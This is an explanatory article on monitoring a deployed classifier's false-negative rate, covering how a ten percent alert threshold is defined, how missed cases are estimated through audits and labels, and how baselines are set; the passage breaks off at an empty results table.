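# Alert Thresholds for a Rising False-Negative Rate in a Deployed Classifier

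## What does a ten percent rise in false negatives mean?

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two groups. A malware scanner sorts files into malicious and harmless, and a moderation filter does the same with messages. The cases a classifier is meant to catch, such as malicious files, are called positives. No classifier catches every positive, and one that worked well at release can get worse because its inputs change, engineers alter the software around it, or somebody learns how to get past it.

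Operators therefore keep measuring a classifier after release. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises customers to record baseline performance and set up alerts for a decline, and it rates the risk of not doing so as high. Some commercial tools track missed positives specifically. Robust Intelligence's *Model Monitors*, the documentation for an AI-testing product, lists a monitor that compares a model's false negative rate with its rate on a reference dataset. A simple alert of this kind fires when the rate rises by a fixed proportion, such as ten percent, over a baseline. To judge that rule, readers need to know which quantity the ten percent is a percentage of.

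### From a score to a miss

Most classifiers compute a score for each case, often between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a decision threshold above which a case counts as positive. Google's introductory machine learning course illustrates this with a spam filter and two emails. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter marks both emails as spam. Raising it to 0.95 leaves their scores unchanged, but the filter then marks only the one that scored 0.99.

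Comparing the classifier's decisions with the truth gives four possible outcomes. Suppose that a malware scanner examines one million files in a week, of which 1,000 are malicious:

| | Scanner flags the file | Scanner lets the file through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious file | 950 true positives (TP) | 50 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
| Harmless file | 1,000 false positives (FP) | 998,000 true negatives (TN) | 999,000 |

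A false negative, or miss, is a positive that the classifier lets through as harmless. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of all positives that end up this way:

FNR = FN / (FN + TP) = 50 / (50 + 950) = 5%

The formula uses only the top row of the table, so the 999,000 harmless files don't affect it. Recall is the share of positives that the classifier catches, here 95%, and recall and the false-negative rate always add up to 100%. In a period with no positives, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the rate is undefined. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, note that the usual conventions substitute a 0 or a 1, which creates artificial steps in monitoring dashboards.

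The 50 is the hardest number in the table to obtain because an operator has to find malicious files that the scanner passed as harmless, usually through later investigation or checks on a sample.

### Three readings of "ten percent"

"Ten percent more false negatives" can mean that the number of misses rose by a tenth, from 50 to 55; that the miss rate rose by a tenth, from 5% to 5.5%; or that the miss rate rose by ten percentage points, from 5% to 15%. In the last case, the miss rate has tripled, and the scanner now misses 150 of every 1,000 malicious files.

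Nobody is likely to confuse 5.5% with 15% once the figures are on the page, though a sentence in a policy document can easily leave the choice open. The count and the relative rise are easier to mix up, because they agree for as long as the number of positives stays the same. They come apart when it changes:

| Week | Malicious files | Misses | FNR | Change in count | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
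| Baseline | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | | |
| Same volume, worse detection | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% | +10% | +10% |
| More files, same detection | 1,100 | 55 | 5.0% | +10% | none |
| Fewer files, worse detection | 800 | 44 | 5.5% | −12% | +10% |

In the week with 1,100 malicious files, the scanner works just as well as before, so an alert on the false-negative count would send engineers looking for a fault that does not exist. In the week with 800, detection gets worse but the count falls, so the alert would not fire.

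Prati and de Faria prove in general that the FNR does not depend on how common positives are. If π is the share of positives among all cases and r is recall, the expected share of true positives is πr and the expected share of false negatives is π(1 − r). In the formula for the FNR, π cancels, which leaves 1 − r.

The result assumes that the additional positives resemble the old ones. If the extra 100 files all belong to a new malware family that the scanner handles badly, the false-negative rate will rise even though nobody has changed the scanner. The count of false negatives is still useful as a measure of exposure, since 55 malicious files got through in the busy week and whoever cleans up after them needs to know that number. But the count is weak evidence of whether the classifier has declined.

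A ten percent alert normally uses a relative threshold, which is set as a proportion of the baseline false-negative rate and so changes with it. If the baseline is 5%, the alert level is 5.5%. A 1% baseline gives an alert level of 1.1%, or one additional miss per 1,000 positives, while a 20% baseline gives 22%, or twenty additional misses per 1,000.

A ten percent threshold can allow many more false negatives when a team applies it to recall instead of the false negative rate (FNR). A ten percent relative fall in recall takes it from 95% to 85.5%, which raises the FNR from 5% to 14.5%, almost three times its baseline. Robust Intelligence lists recall and the FNR as separate monitors. The two carry the same information, but an operator who set the same percentage threshold for both would get very different safeguards.

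### Why overall accuracy barely moves

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. For the scanner, it is 950 plus 998,000 out of a million, or 99.895%. If the FNR doubles to 10%, the scanner catches 900 malicious files instead of 950. Twice as many malicious files get through, but accuracy drops by only 0.005 percentage points, to 99.890%. A dashboard that rounds to one decimal place shows 99.9% in both weeks.

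This happens because positives are rare. In Google's extreme example, positives make up 1% of the data, so a model that always predicts "negative" is 99% accurate but useless. With the scanner's numbers, a program that passed every file would be 99.9% accurate, slightly better than the real scanner, because it would never flag a harmless file by mistake.

Accuracy can also change while detection stays the same. Prati and de Faria show that accuracy depends on how common positives are, unless the classifier is equally good on positives and negatives. If malicious files doubled to 2,000 in a million and the scanner's two error rates stayed the same, its total errors would rise from 1,050 to about 1,099, or nearly 5%. Such a shift alone can trigger monitors that track the overall error rate. On synthetic data streams and four real datasets, the error-rate monitors raised excess false alarms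 of this sort, while a monitor that tracked positives and negatives separately did not. So there is a good case for putting the alert on the FNR itself, even though it is harder to measure.

### What makes the rate rise

Recall at any moment is the average chance that the classifier flags a case, taken over the positives at that moment. Apart from counting errors, a rise in the FNR must therefore come from a change in the positives as they reach the classifier (through drift, broken data pipelines or evasion) or a change in its decision rule (through a new threshold or poisoned training data).

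Drift is a change, not caused by an attacker, in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct labels. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of card fraud. Customers' spending habits change in the holiday season, so a fraudulent purchase that would have stood out in October may look like gift shopping in December. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, also distinguish drift by how it happens over time. It can be abrupt, gradual (old and new patterns coexist for a while), or incremental (a continuous change with no clear before and after).

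A broken data pipeline has a similar effect. When the software that prepares the inputs fails, a field can arrive empty or in the wrong unit, and the classifier scores distorted data. *Alerts in ML Monitoring*, a guide from the machine-learning management platform MLflow, warns that such a fault can silently degrade the inputs before any measure of the model's performance changes.

In an evasion attack, an adversary alters a case so that the finished model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 that attackers had doctored. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using sophisticated optimisation.

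The decision threshold is the only cause on the list that an operator controls completely. Raising it reduces false positives but increases misses. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of monitoring for a space launcher, reports that attempts to raise its detection thresholds to reduce false positives led to more missed alarms. There can be good reasons for such a change. In the same study, prevalence was 75% in the training data but only 15% in the setting of use, and a standard correction, 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.15), put the appropriate threshold at 0.83 instead of 0.75. A monitor that compares the FNR before and after a change like this will correctly show a rise in misses, but the remedy is to talk to whoever moved the threshold.

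Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train or retrain a model. Unlike evasion, which disguises a case to get it past an unchanged model, poisoning changes the model, so cases may get through undisguised. Vassilev and colleagues describe several large-scale efforts against Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers sent millions of emails to distort what the filter learned so that other malicious mail would get through. They also describe detectors that guard industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with drift, and an attacker who mimics the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can train the detector to ignore a real attack later.

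Any of these causes can produce the same FNR of 5.5%, so an operator who receives the alert knows only that something may have changed and needs to investigate separately to find out what.

### The alert in numbers, and its two errors

Suppose the scanner's operator obtains correct labels for 1,000 malicious files every week and compares later weeks against a baseline rate of 5%, or 50 misses. A relative threshold of ten percent puts the alert level at 5.5%, so the alert fires when the scanner misses more than 55 files in a week. If the true rate settles at 5.5%, about five more malicious files get through each week, or about 260 a year.

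A 5.5% false-negative rate equals 55 misses only in a week with 1,000 labelled positives. In a week with 1,100, it equals 60.5 misses, so hard-coding 55 as the threshold turns an alert on the rate back into an alert on the count.

Each week's count is also a sample, so it varies by chance around the number expected from the true rate. The alert can therefore be wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, the true rate is still 5%, but an unlucky week brings 58 misses and the alert fires. In a missed detection, the true rate has risen to 6%, but a lucky week brings 52 misses and the alert does not fire. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which concerns monitors for language model output, treats these errors as false alarm risk and missed detection risk, and matches them to type I and type II errors in statistical testing. Lowering the limit to 52 misses would catch more real rises but produce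 more false alarms, and raising it to 65 would do the reverse.

A late alert is also a partial failure. In their tests of drift detectors, Cerqueira and colleagues count an alarm as correct only if it falls within an acceptable window around the change, and they count the drift as missed if the window closes without an alarm. The detection delay is the time between a real rise and the alert, or the number of labelled positives that arrive in between. The harm it does depends on the size of the rise. Compared with the baseline, each week of delay lets through about 50 more malicious files if the scanner's true rate has doubled to 10%, and about five more if it has risen to 5.5%.

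## How can missed cases be counted in a live system?

The alert at 5.5% depends on the number of misses, which the scanner cannot supply. Analysts can check the 1,950 files it flagged, but the 50 misses are among the 998,050 it passed and look the same as harmless files in the logs. Something other than the scanner has to expose them. Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, gives the example of machine translation, where people use badly wrong translations because they don't know they are wrong.

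Operators can learn about misses from later outcomes, user reports, a second detector, known positives they insert, or audits of cases the classifier passed. Each method finds some kinds of miss more easily than others.

### Outcomes, reports and second detectors

In some applications, the operator eventually learns the correct answer without looking for it. A cardholder disputes an unfamiliar purchase, and the bank learns that its fraud classifier missed a fraudulent payment. A patient whom a screening program cleared returns with the disease. Huyen calls such answers natural labels.

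Natural labels are incomplete, since a cardholder who never reads the statement won't dispute a fraudulent charge. In medicine, the classifier can influence which labels exist. If a doctor trusts a negative result and orders no further test, the missed disease may never enter the records. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting acute coronary syndrome from electrocardiograms, uses the term "selective labels" for outcomes recorded only for cases selected by an earlier decision.

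User reports have a similar gap. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. The paper explains that users under-report many harms, that some don't report content they went looking for, and that rare violations produce too few reports to monitor. Prevalence at Pinterest correlates only weakly with confirmed reports. Users will notice malware that locks their files and demands money, but probably not malware that quietly copies their passwords.

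A second detector, such as a scanner from another company, can find misses without relying on user complaints. Suppose it catches 90% of the malicious files the first scanner caught, plus 45 files that the first scanner missed and analysts confirm are malicious. If the two scanners err independently, the second should also have caught 90% of the first one's misses, so the first scanner missed an estimated 45 / 0.9 = 50 files in total. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

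But scanners trained on similar samples tend to miss the same files. If the second scanner caught 93% of the files the first one caught, but only 20 of the 50 it missed, the calculation would give about 22 misses instead of 50, and an FNR of 2.2%.

### Known positives inserted as tests

An operator can avoid searching for missed cases by inserting files known to be malicious into the live stream, recording which ones the scanner misses, and removing them before they reach anyone. The operator already knows the correct label for every test file. The files also go through the real data pipeline, so if a field starts arriving empty, the scanner may miss test files that it used to catch.

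This method measures the FNR on the inserted files, which can differ a lot from the FNR on real attacks. If the scanner's developers trained it on those same files, it will catch nearly all of them while missing this month's malware. The operator therefore has to keep the test files out of the training data and replace them as real malware changes. Even then, nobody can insert a kind of malware that nobody has found yet. So inserted positives are good evidence that a scanner has broken and weaker evidence that it is keeping up with attackers. (The same collection can also serve to test new model versions before release.)

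### Verification bias

Operators usually check flagged cases much more thoroughly than passed ones, so an FNR calculated from the checked cases alone comes out too low. Medical statisticians have studied this error, called verification bias, since the 1980s. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), a tutorial, explains that patients who test negative are less likely to get the definitive test because they are presumably healthy.

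Another reason is the effort involved. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which concerns errors in AI-made labels, points out that false positives take little work to measure because the flagged records are few and reading a sample of them is enough. That sample contains no missed cases, so it can't be used to estimate the miss rate.

If the scanner's operator checks only flagged files, the measured FNR is 0 / 950. If users also report 10 of the 50 misses, the measured FNR is 10 / 960, or about 1%.

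*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) measured this error in simulations of algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a given condition. In the simulations, reviewers checked every patient the algorithm flagged and a sample of those it did not flag. Treating the checked patients as the whole population overstated recall by an average of 12.9 percentage points across 162 scenarios. The true FNR averaged about 15%, so the measured FNR averaged about 2%.

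A relative alert can still work despite this bias if the bias stays constant. Suppose users always report 20% of misses. When misses rise from 50 to 55, reports rise from 10 to 11, and the measured FNR correctly rises by about ten percent. But the measured FNR rises by the same amount if the scanner is unchanged and users start reporting 22% of misses, perhaps because somebody made the report button easier to find.

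Statisticians can correct for verification bias by giving more weight to checked cases of the kinds that reviewers rarely check. The usual corrections assume that, among cases that look alike in the records, the chance of a check doesn't depend on their true class. User reports violate this assumption, because people report a file when it has harmed them. In a random audit, the assumption holds because the operator sets the chance of a check.

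### What a random audit finds

If reviewers examine 10,000 files drawn at random from the 998,050 that the scanner passed, they find an average of 10,000 × 50 / 998,050, or about 0.5 misses. In about six weeks out of ten they find none, and the estimated FNR is zero. In about three weeks out of ten they find exactly one. Each audited file represents about 100 passed files, so finding one miss gives an estimate of about 100 misses and an FNR of 9.5%. The audit cannot produce an estimate between zero and 9.5%, although the true rate is 5%.

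An audit that finds no misses still sets an upper limit on how many there could be. Tang and colleagues set this limit at the largest number of misses that would leave at least a 2.5% chance of finding none. For the scanner, that is 366 misses, or an FNR of 28%. Meta publishes only upper limits for violations too rare to estimate precisely, and warns that small changes in such a limit may not be statistically significant.

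Enlarging the audit makes the estimate more precise, but only slowly. The ten percent alert requires telling 50 misses from 55. Reviewers would have to examine two thirds of all passed files, or about 665,000 a week, to get the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) down to 5 misses.

Audits are easier when positives are common, but small audits are still imprecise. Tang and colleagues tested their audit method on an algorithm that looks for recurrences of breast cancer. Reviewers had already read every patient's chart, so the team knew that the algorithm missed 37% of recurrences within three years. They simulated 500 audits, each with a random sample of 125 patients the algorithm had passed. The middle 95% of the estimates ranged from 13% to 55%, even though recurrences were about 40 times as common among passed patients as malicious files are in the scanner's stream.

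### Sampling near the decision threshold

Many misses have scores just under the decision threshold, so reviewers can find more of them by auditing that range more heavily. To keep the estimate fair, the analyst weights each miss by the inverse of the probability that the audit would select it. If πᵢ is that probability for passed file i, then:

Estimated FN = sum of 1/πᵢ over all the misses that reviewers find

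Estimated FNR = estimated FN / (TP + estimated FN)

A miss that had a 40% chance of selection counts as 2.5 misses, and one that had a 1% chance counts as 100. The first line is a Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is correct on average whatever probabilities the operator chooses, as long as none is zero. The second line assumes that analysts check every flagged file. If they check only a sample, TP needs the same weighting.

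Suppose that 20,000 of the passed files have scores near the threshold and contain 40 of the 50 misses. The other 10 are confident misses, meaning malicious files with scores so low that the scanner treats them as plainly harmless. The operator spends 8,000 of the 10,000 reviews near the threshold:

| Passed files | Number | Misses | Audited | Weight | Misses found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
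| Near the threshold | 20,000 | 40 | 8,000 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Low score | 978,050 | 10 | 2,000 | 489 | 0.02 |

Reviewers now find about 16 misses a week instead of half a miss. For the 40 misses near the threshold, the standard error of the estimated count falls from 63 to 8.

For the 10 confident misses, the standard error rises from 31 to 70. In 98 weeks out of 100, reviewers find none of them and the estimated FNR is around 4%. In the other two weeks, finding one adds 489 estimated misses and raises the estimated FNR to about 36%. For both groups combined, the standard error is 70, the same as for the simple random audit. The best split for these numbers would put only about 2,200 reviews near the threshold and reduce the standard error to 40, but the operator couldn't calculate it without already knowing where the misses are.

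A new problem may also first appear as confident misses. If a new malware family adds ten files a week with very low scores, the true FNR rises to 6%, but in 96 weeks out of 100 the reviewers still find no confident misses and the estimate stays near 4%. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to run language models over databases, describes the same failure. When a model systematically gives low scores to one group of positives, sampling by score misses that group and biases the recall estimate. The paper's remedy is to mix in some uniform sampling, so that every record has a minimum chance of selection.

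*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) deals with the shortage of positives by finding the score ranges where they are concentrated and sampling only there. This reduces the number of labels needed, but an audit that used only this method would never find the positives that the classifier confidently labeled negative.

The benefit of score-based sampling varies widely in practice. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues select content in proportion to its views and its risk score, with a small constant that gives every item some chance of selection. For the same number of labels, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. But relying too heavily on the score can make estimates less precise. In their simulation, weighting selection by the fourth power of the score produced a confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as simple proportional weighting did, because a few items with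 very large weights dominated each estimate.

Tang and colleagues gained much less from using predicted risk to decide which passed patients to review. It reduced the error by about 4% in simulations where risk was a strong guide, and it gave no consistent benefit on the breast cancer data. This is probably because Pinterest uses its score to rank everything that users viewed, whereas Tang and colleagues used theirs to rank only patients whom the cancer algorithm had already rated as unlikely cases.

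### Errors in the labels

So far, we have assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. Meta acknowledges that its reviewers sometimes do, and it may have two people label the same sample, with a third to settle disagreements. Many operators now use large language models (LLMs) to label cases because they are much cheaper than human reviewers. Dobi and colleagues report that LLMs cut Pinterest's cost per label by about 95%. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company can typically detect week-to-week changes in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%.

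When misses are rare, the most damaging labelling error is to mark a harmless case as a miss. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks one harmless file in 1,000 as malicious. The random audit of 10,000 files would then produce about 10 false misses, on top of the expected 0.5 real ones. Multiplying the total by 100 gives more than 1,000 estimated misses and raises the estimated FNR from 5% to 52%. Overlooking a tenth of the real misses would lower the estimate by only about a tenth.

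There is a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula. If r is the labeller's recall and f is its false-positive rate:

True share of misses = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to LLM-made labels and adds a confidence interval. But the correction needs a very precise value of f. In the scanner's audit, an error of 0.01 percentage points in f shifts the result by about 100 misses, twice the true number. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which f was estimated from three labels and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

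Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used LLMs to grade the answers of two other models and corrected both sets of grades with error rates measured on only one of those models. In one test, the corrected comparison confidently favoured the wrong model because the grader's error rates differed between the two. Alerts always compare two periods, so an operator who corrects this week's audit with error rates measured a year ago runs the same risk if the malware has become harder to label.

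Changing the labeller can have a similar effect. Dobi and colleagues compared several LLMs with a single human reviewer on one policy. Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points below the reviewer's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above. Switching between the two models would change the number of real misses found by more than ten percent, even if the classifier stayed the same.

For the scanner, the simplest protection is to review every suspected miss again, more carefully. There are only about ten a week, and each false one that this review fails to catch adds 100 to the estimate. The second reviewer should not see the first verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the LLM's verdict, which biases human labels towards it.

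### How long to wait for a label

Some misses take a long time to surface, so the operator has to decide how long to wait for evidence before counting a case as negative. Huyen describes this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A short wait gives earlier figures, but it counts some positives as negatives because the evidence hasn't arrived. In card fraud, customers typically have one to three months to dispute a payment. Labels that late are fine for a quarterly report, but fraud may bankrupt a small business before the bank fixes a faulty classifier.

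Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated what such delays do to an alert. Their classifier predicted, from survey answers, whether people working in technology had sought treatment for their mental health. Over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each, the simulation weakened the link between treatment and one answer on which the classifier relied heavily. The alert was set to fire when precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, fell more than 5% below its starting value of 78%. (The results imply five percentage points, because a relative fall of 6% set off no alert.)

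| Label delay | First alert |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6, about day 10 |
| One week | Step 10, about day 17 |
| One month | None within 20 steps |
| One year | None within 20 steps |

The result for the one-month delay partly reflects the simulation's length. The labels that set off the first alert would have arrived at step 24, around day 40, shortly after the simulation ended.

The experiment tested an alert on precision but not on the FNR. Over the same 20 steps, recall fell from 83% to 73%, so the FNR rose from about 17% to 27%. An FNR alert would have the same delay and would also need labels for cases the classifier had passed, whereas precision needs labels only for flagged cases. Some monitors avoid the delay by tracking inputs and scores instead of labels.

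A short wait can also hide a rise completely. Suppose that half of the scanner's misses come to light within a week, 80% within four weeks and 95% within twelve:

| Wait | Measured FNR at 50 misses | Measured FNR at 100 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 4 weeks | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| 12 weeks | 4.8% | 9.5% |

The operator has to compare miss rates measured after the same wait. If the usual rate after one week is 2.6% and misses double, the one-week rate rises to about 5.3%. That is clearly high compared with 2.6%, but it would not set off an alert at 5.5% based on the full baseline of 5%. Cases that have not yet had their full wait should be left out of the calculation. Tang and colleagues followed this rule with their cancer patients, counting a patient as free of recurrence at five years only if the chart covered five years.

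Figures of the same age are comparable only while misses are found at the same speed. If investigators work through a backlog and find 60% of misses in the first week instead of 50%, the one-week figure rises from 2.6% to 3.1%. That increase would trigger an alert set for a ten percent relative rise, even though the scanner is working exactly as before.

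## How should the baseline be set?

A relative alert compares each week's false-negative rate with a baseline, so an error in the baseline moves the alert level. Suppose the scanner really misses 5% of malicious files. If its operator records a baseline of 3%, the alert level is 3.3% and the alert fires almost every week. If the operator records 8%, the alert level is 8.8%, and the true rate can rise by three quarters before an average week reaches that level.

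Operators can usually choose from four figures for the baseline: the false-negative rate in the last test before release, the rate during a supervised period of live use, the rate in the same season last year, and an average of recent weeks. Machine-learning research offers little evidence for choosing between them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 publications. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, only nine had evaluated it in live use. Much of the practical advice on baselines comes from hospitals and public-health agencies, which have long charted error rates and case counts.

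### Four possible baselines

The false-negative rate from pre-release testing is available on the first day, and developers usually know the correct label of every test file. But this rate is often lower than the live rate. Test files tend to come from the same collection as the training files, so near copies of the same malware can appear in both. Developers may also have picked the model version that did best on that test. Test files also leave out malware that nobody has recognised yet, as do the known positives that an operator inserts into live traffic.

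Even a realistic test result goes out of date. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed an unchanged fraud model through four successive periods. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Fraud also became rarer during the steepest part of the fall, which lowers precision by itself, so the rise in the miss rate can't be calculated from F1 alone.

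In a supervised period of live use, the operator labels more cases than usual, looks for faults, and calculates the FNR from the traffic that the alert will later cover. This solves most of the problems with the pre-release figure, provided that the period is long enough. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, simulated monitors at four clinical sites. The monitors looked for artificial changes in a model's scores, not for misses, but the experiment compared several sources of reference data:

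| Reference data | Changed batches detected | Unchanged batches that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release scores, all sites together | 90% | 35% |
| Pre-release scores, same site only | 86% | 14% |
| First batch of live scores | 66% | 20% |

The pooled reference caused many false alarms, probably because no site resembled the average of all four. The live reference did worst at detecting changes, but it consisted of one small batch, and its results varied widely. So the experiment is evidence only against very short live baselines.

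A comparison with the same season last year, meant to allow for seasonal change, can hide what happened in between. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a guide to monitoring health services, gives the example of a report that found patients' average length of stay in December much the same as a year earlier. A monthly chart showed that December was the seventh month of continuous improvement. The guide also warns that calendar months can differ from year to year, because Easter and Ramadan move and nobody can predict when flu will arrive. For the scanner, last year's figure may also come from a different model.

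A rolling average of recent weeks needs no special preparation and smooths out chance variation, but it changes slowly. A guide from NHS England and NHS Improvement notes that consecutive 12-month averages share 11 months, and that a change in the average may come from the old month that dropped out. In the guide's data on staff sickness, the rolling averages for September 2017 and January 2018 looked similar, although September was unusually good and January unusually bad.

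The labels for the baseline and for later weeks must come from the same process, whichever baseline period the operator chooses. If the 5% baseline comes from a fully labelled test but the weekly figure counts only the fifth of misses that users report, the alert won't fire until the scanner misses about 225 of every 1,000 malicious files. If the baseline instead came from user reports and the weekly figure from full labelling, the baseline would be about 1% and the alert would fire at once.

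### Frozen or rolling?

A frozen baseline stays fixed at one validated value until somebody records a decision to change it. A rolling baseline is recalculated as new data arrive. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which concerns online retail data, uses both designs, comparing each new batch with a fixed set from before any drift and with the data just before that batch. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) measures drift in a credit model against a reference that typically covers the last three years.

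| | Frozen baseline | Rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal change | May cause an alert in the same season every year | Adjusts after a delay, then stays too high for a while when the season ends |
| Model update | Shows a lasting step until somebody approves a new baseline | Treats the new level as normal within a few weeks, whether it is better or worse |
| Slow decline | The gap grows until it reaches the alert level | The baseline rises too, so the gap may never reach the alert level |

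The last row shows the strongest reason to freeze the baseline. If the true FNR rises by 0.05 percentage points a week from 5%, it reaches 5.5% after ten weeks. But it is never more than about 0.23 points above the average of the preceding eight weeks, so a rolling alert would fire only by chance.

Some monitors leave a gap between the rolling baseline and the period under test, which keeps the newest data out of the baseline. This only delays the point at which a decline enters the baseline, because the decline may last longer than the gap. A rolling baseline is still useful for finding sudden faults, such as a broken data field, and an operator can run one beside a frozen baseline.

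Seasonal alerts need a separate remedy. The operator can set a different frozen baseline for each condition, but splitting the data leaves fewer cases for each baseline, so this helps only if the conditions really differ. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* tested separate baselines for weekdays and weekends in medical data. The separate baselines improved detection in US military data, where the day of the week had a strong effect, but made it slightly worse in hospital emergency department data, where there was no such effect.

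### When to reset a frozen baseline

A frozen baseline can become too high as well as too low. If engineers improve the scanner and its FNR falls to 4%, an alert set at 5.5% will fire only after the rate rises by almost 40%, instead of 10% as before. The operator therefore needs to reset the baseline sometimes, but it is hard to prevent resets that hide a decline in performance.

NHS England and NHS Improvement recommend recalculating a chart's limits only when a change is statistically significant, the team can identify its cause, and it has lasted for enough data points. In their guide's dice example, an analyst recalculated the limits too soon, using only four points after a real change. The new limits then flagged three later points as unusual, although the dice had not changed again.

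*Introducing qicharts2*, a guide to charting software for healthcare, adds that the change should be in the desired direction and likely to continue. It advises against software that starts a new baseline automatically whenever it detects a shift. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) uses a procedure of this kind, which replaces the oldest reference samples with the new data after each detected drift. This suits a study of how often a dataset changes, but in a safety monitor, the data showing a decline would become part of the new baseline.

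For the scanner, these principles lead to different actions in different cases:

- After a model update, the operator should test the old and new versions on the same malicious files, then measure the new version's baseline in a fresh supervised period. Until that period ends, the old baseline stays in force.
- If the decision threshold moves, the operator can recalculate the baseline from the stored scores of the original labelled files.
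- When the labelling method changes, reviewers should label one set of files both ways, so that the operator can separate the effect of the method from any change in the scanner.
- After a lasting improvement with a known cause, the baseline should come down.
- An unexplained rise is never a reason to reset.

A deliberate change can also raise the FNR, for example when a company accepts more misses to get fewer false positives. Setting the new baseline then means deciding how much harm to accept, so the person responsible for the consequences of missed malware should approve it. That person should first hear from the engineers and the reviewers who label the files. The engineers shouldn't approve it alone, because a higher baseline makes their model look better. The record should state the old and new rates, the data behind them and the reason for the change. If the original baseline stays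 on the chart, later readers can see the total change across several resets.

Clearing an alarm is separate from setting the baseline. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes a monitor that adds up evidence over time and resets the total to zero after an investigation, which leaves the baseline unchanged.

### The baseline is an estimate

Suppose the operator sets the baseline from one week in which the classifier missed 50 of 1,000 malicious files. The measured FNR is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%. The alert is meant to detect a 10% relative rise, from 5% to 5.5%, which is much smaller than the width of that interval.

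If the true rate is 5%, about one week in five brings 44 misses or fewer. An operator who set the baseline from a week with 44 misses would put the alert level at 4.84%, below the scanner's normal rate. The alert would then fire in nearly six weeks out of ten with no change in the scanner. A week with 56 misses or more is about equally likely. A baseline set from a week with 56 misses would be 5.6%, which puts the alert level at 6.16%, and the true rate would have to rise by 23% for an average week to reach it.

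Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, measured this effect for disease monitors that accumulate evidence over time. They set each monitor's limit so that false alarms should come at least 150 periods apart on average, but estimated the normal case rate from a limited sample. In every setting they simulated, 40% to 60% of the monitors gave false alarms more often than planned. One remedy is to raise the limit until the monitor meets its target for nearly all the baseline samples that chance could have produced.

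Setting the alert level from the top of the baseline's interval protects against false alarms but makes real rises easier to miss. If the scanner's operator took the top of the one-week interval, 6.5%, and raised it by a tenth, the alert level would be about 7.2%. A larger baseline sample is better if the operator can get one.

How large it must be depends on how much data the later period contains. Suppose the two periods have the same number of positives, n. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5%. The standard approximation is:

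n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.055 × 0.945) / 0.005² ≈ 24,600

The first bracket contains the normal-distribution values for a one-sided 5% error and 80% power. The second bracket adds the chance variation in the two periods. The divisor is the square of the difference the operator wants to detect. At 1,000 labelled positives a week, each period would last about 25 weeks.

A longer baseline shortens the later period. With a full year of baseline data, or 52,000 positives, the operator needs about 16,600 later positives instead of 24,600. With fewer than about 11,700 in the baseline, no amount of later data gives an 80% chance of detection, because the error in the baseline alone is too large. (If the operator knew the baseline exactly, about 12,100 later positives would be enough.)

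NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts*, a guide to the same charting methods, sets a minimum of 20 data points for calculating limits on its standard chart. Twenty weeks of scanner data would contain 20,000 positives and narrow the interval to about 4.7–5.3%.

### How much history to use

More history reduces chance error, but it also brings in older conditions. Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2008), in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks*, tested this trade-off on daily reports of Ross River virus disease in Western Australia from 1991 to 2004. Two epidemiologists identified 15 outbreaks in the records. The researchers then ran the same detection method with rolling baselines of four lengths, leaving a gap of two days before the day under test. They adjusted each version to give about one false alarm per 200 days without an outbreak:

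| Baseline | Outbreaks detected | Detected within 7 days | Median delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
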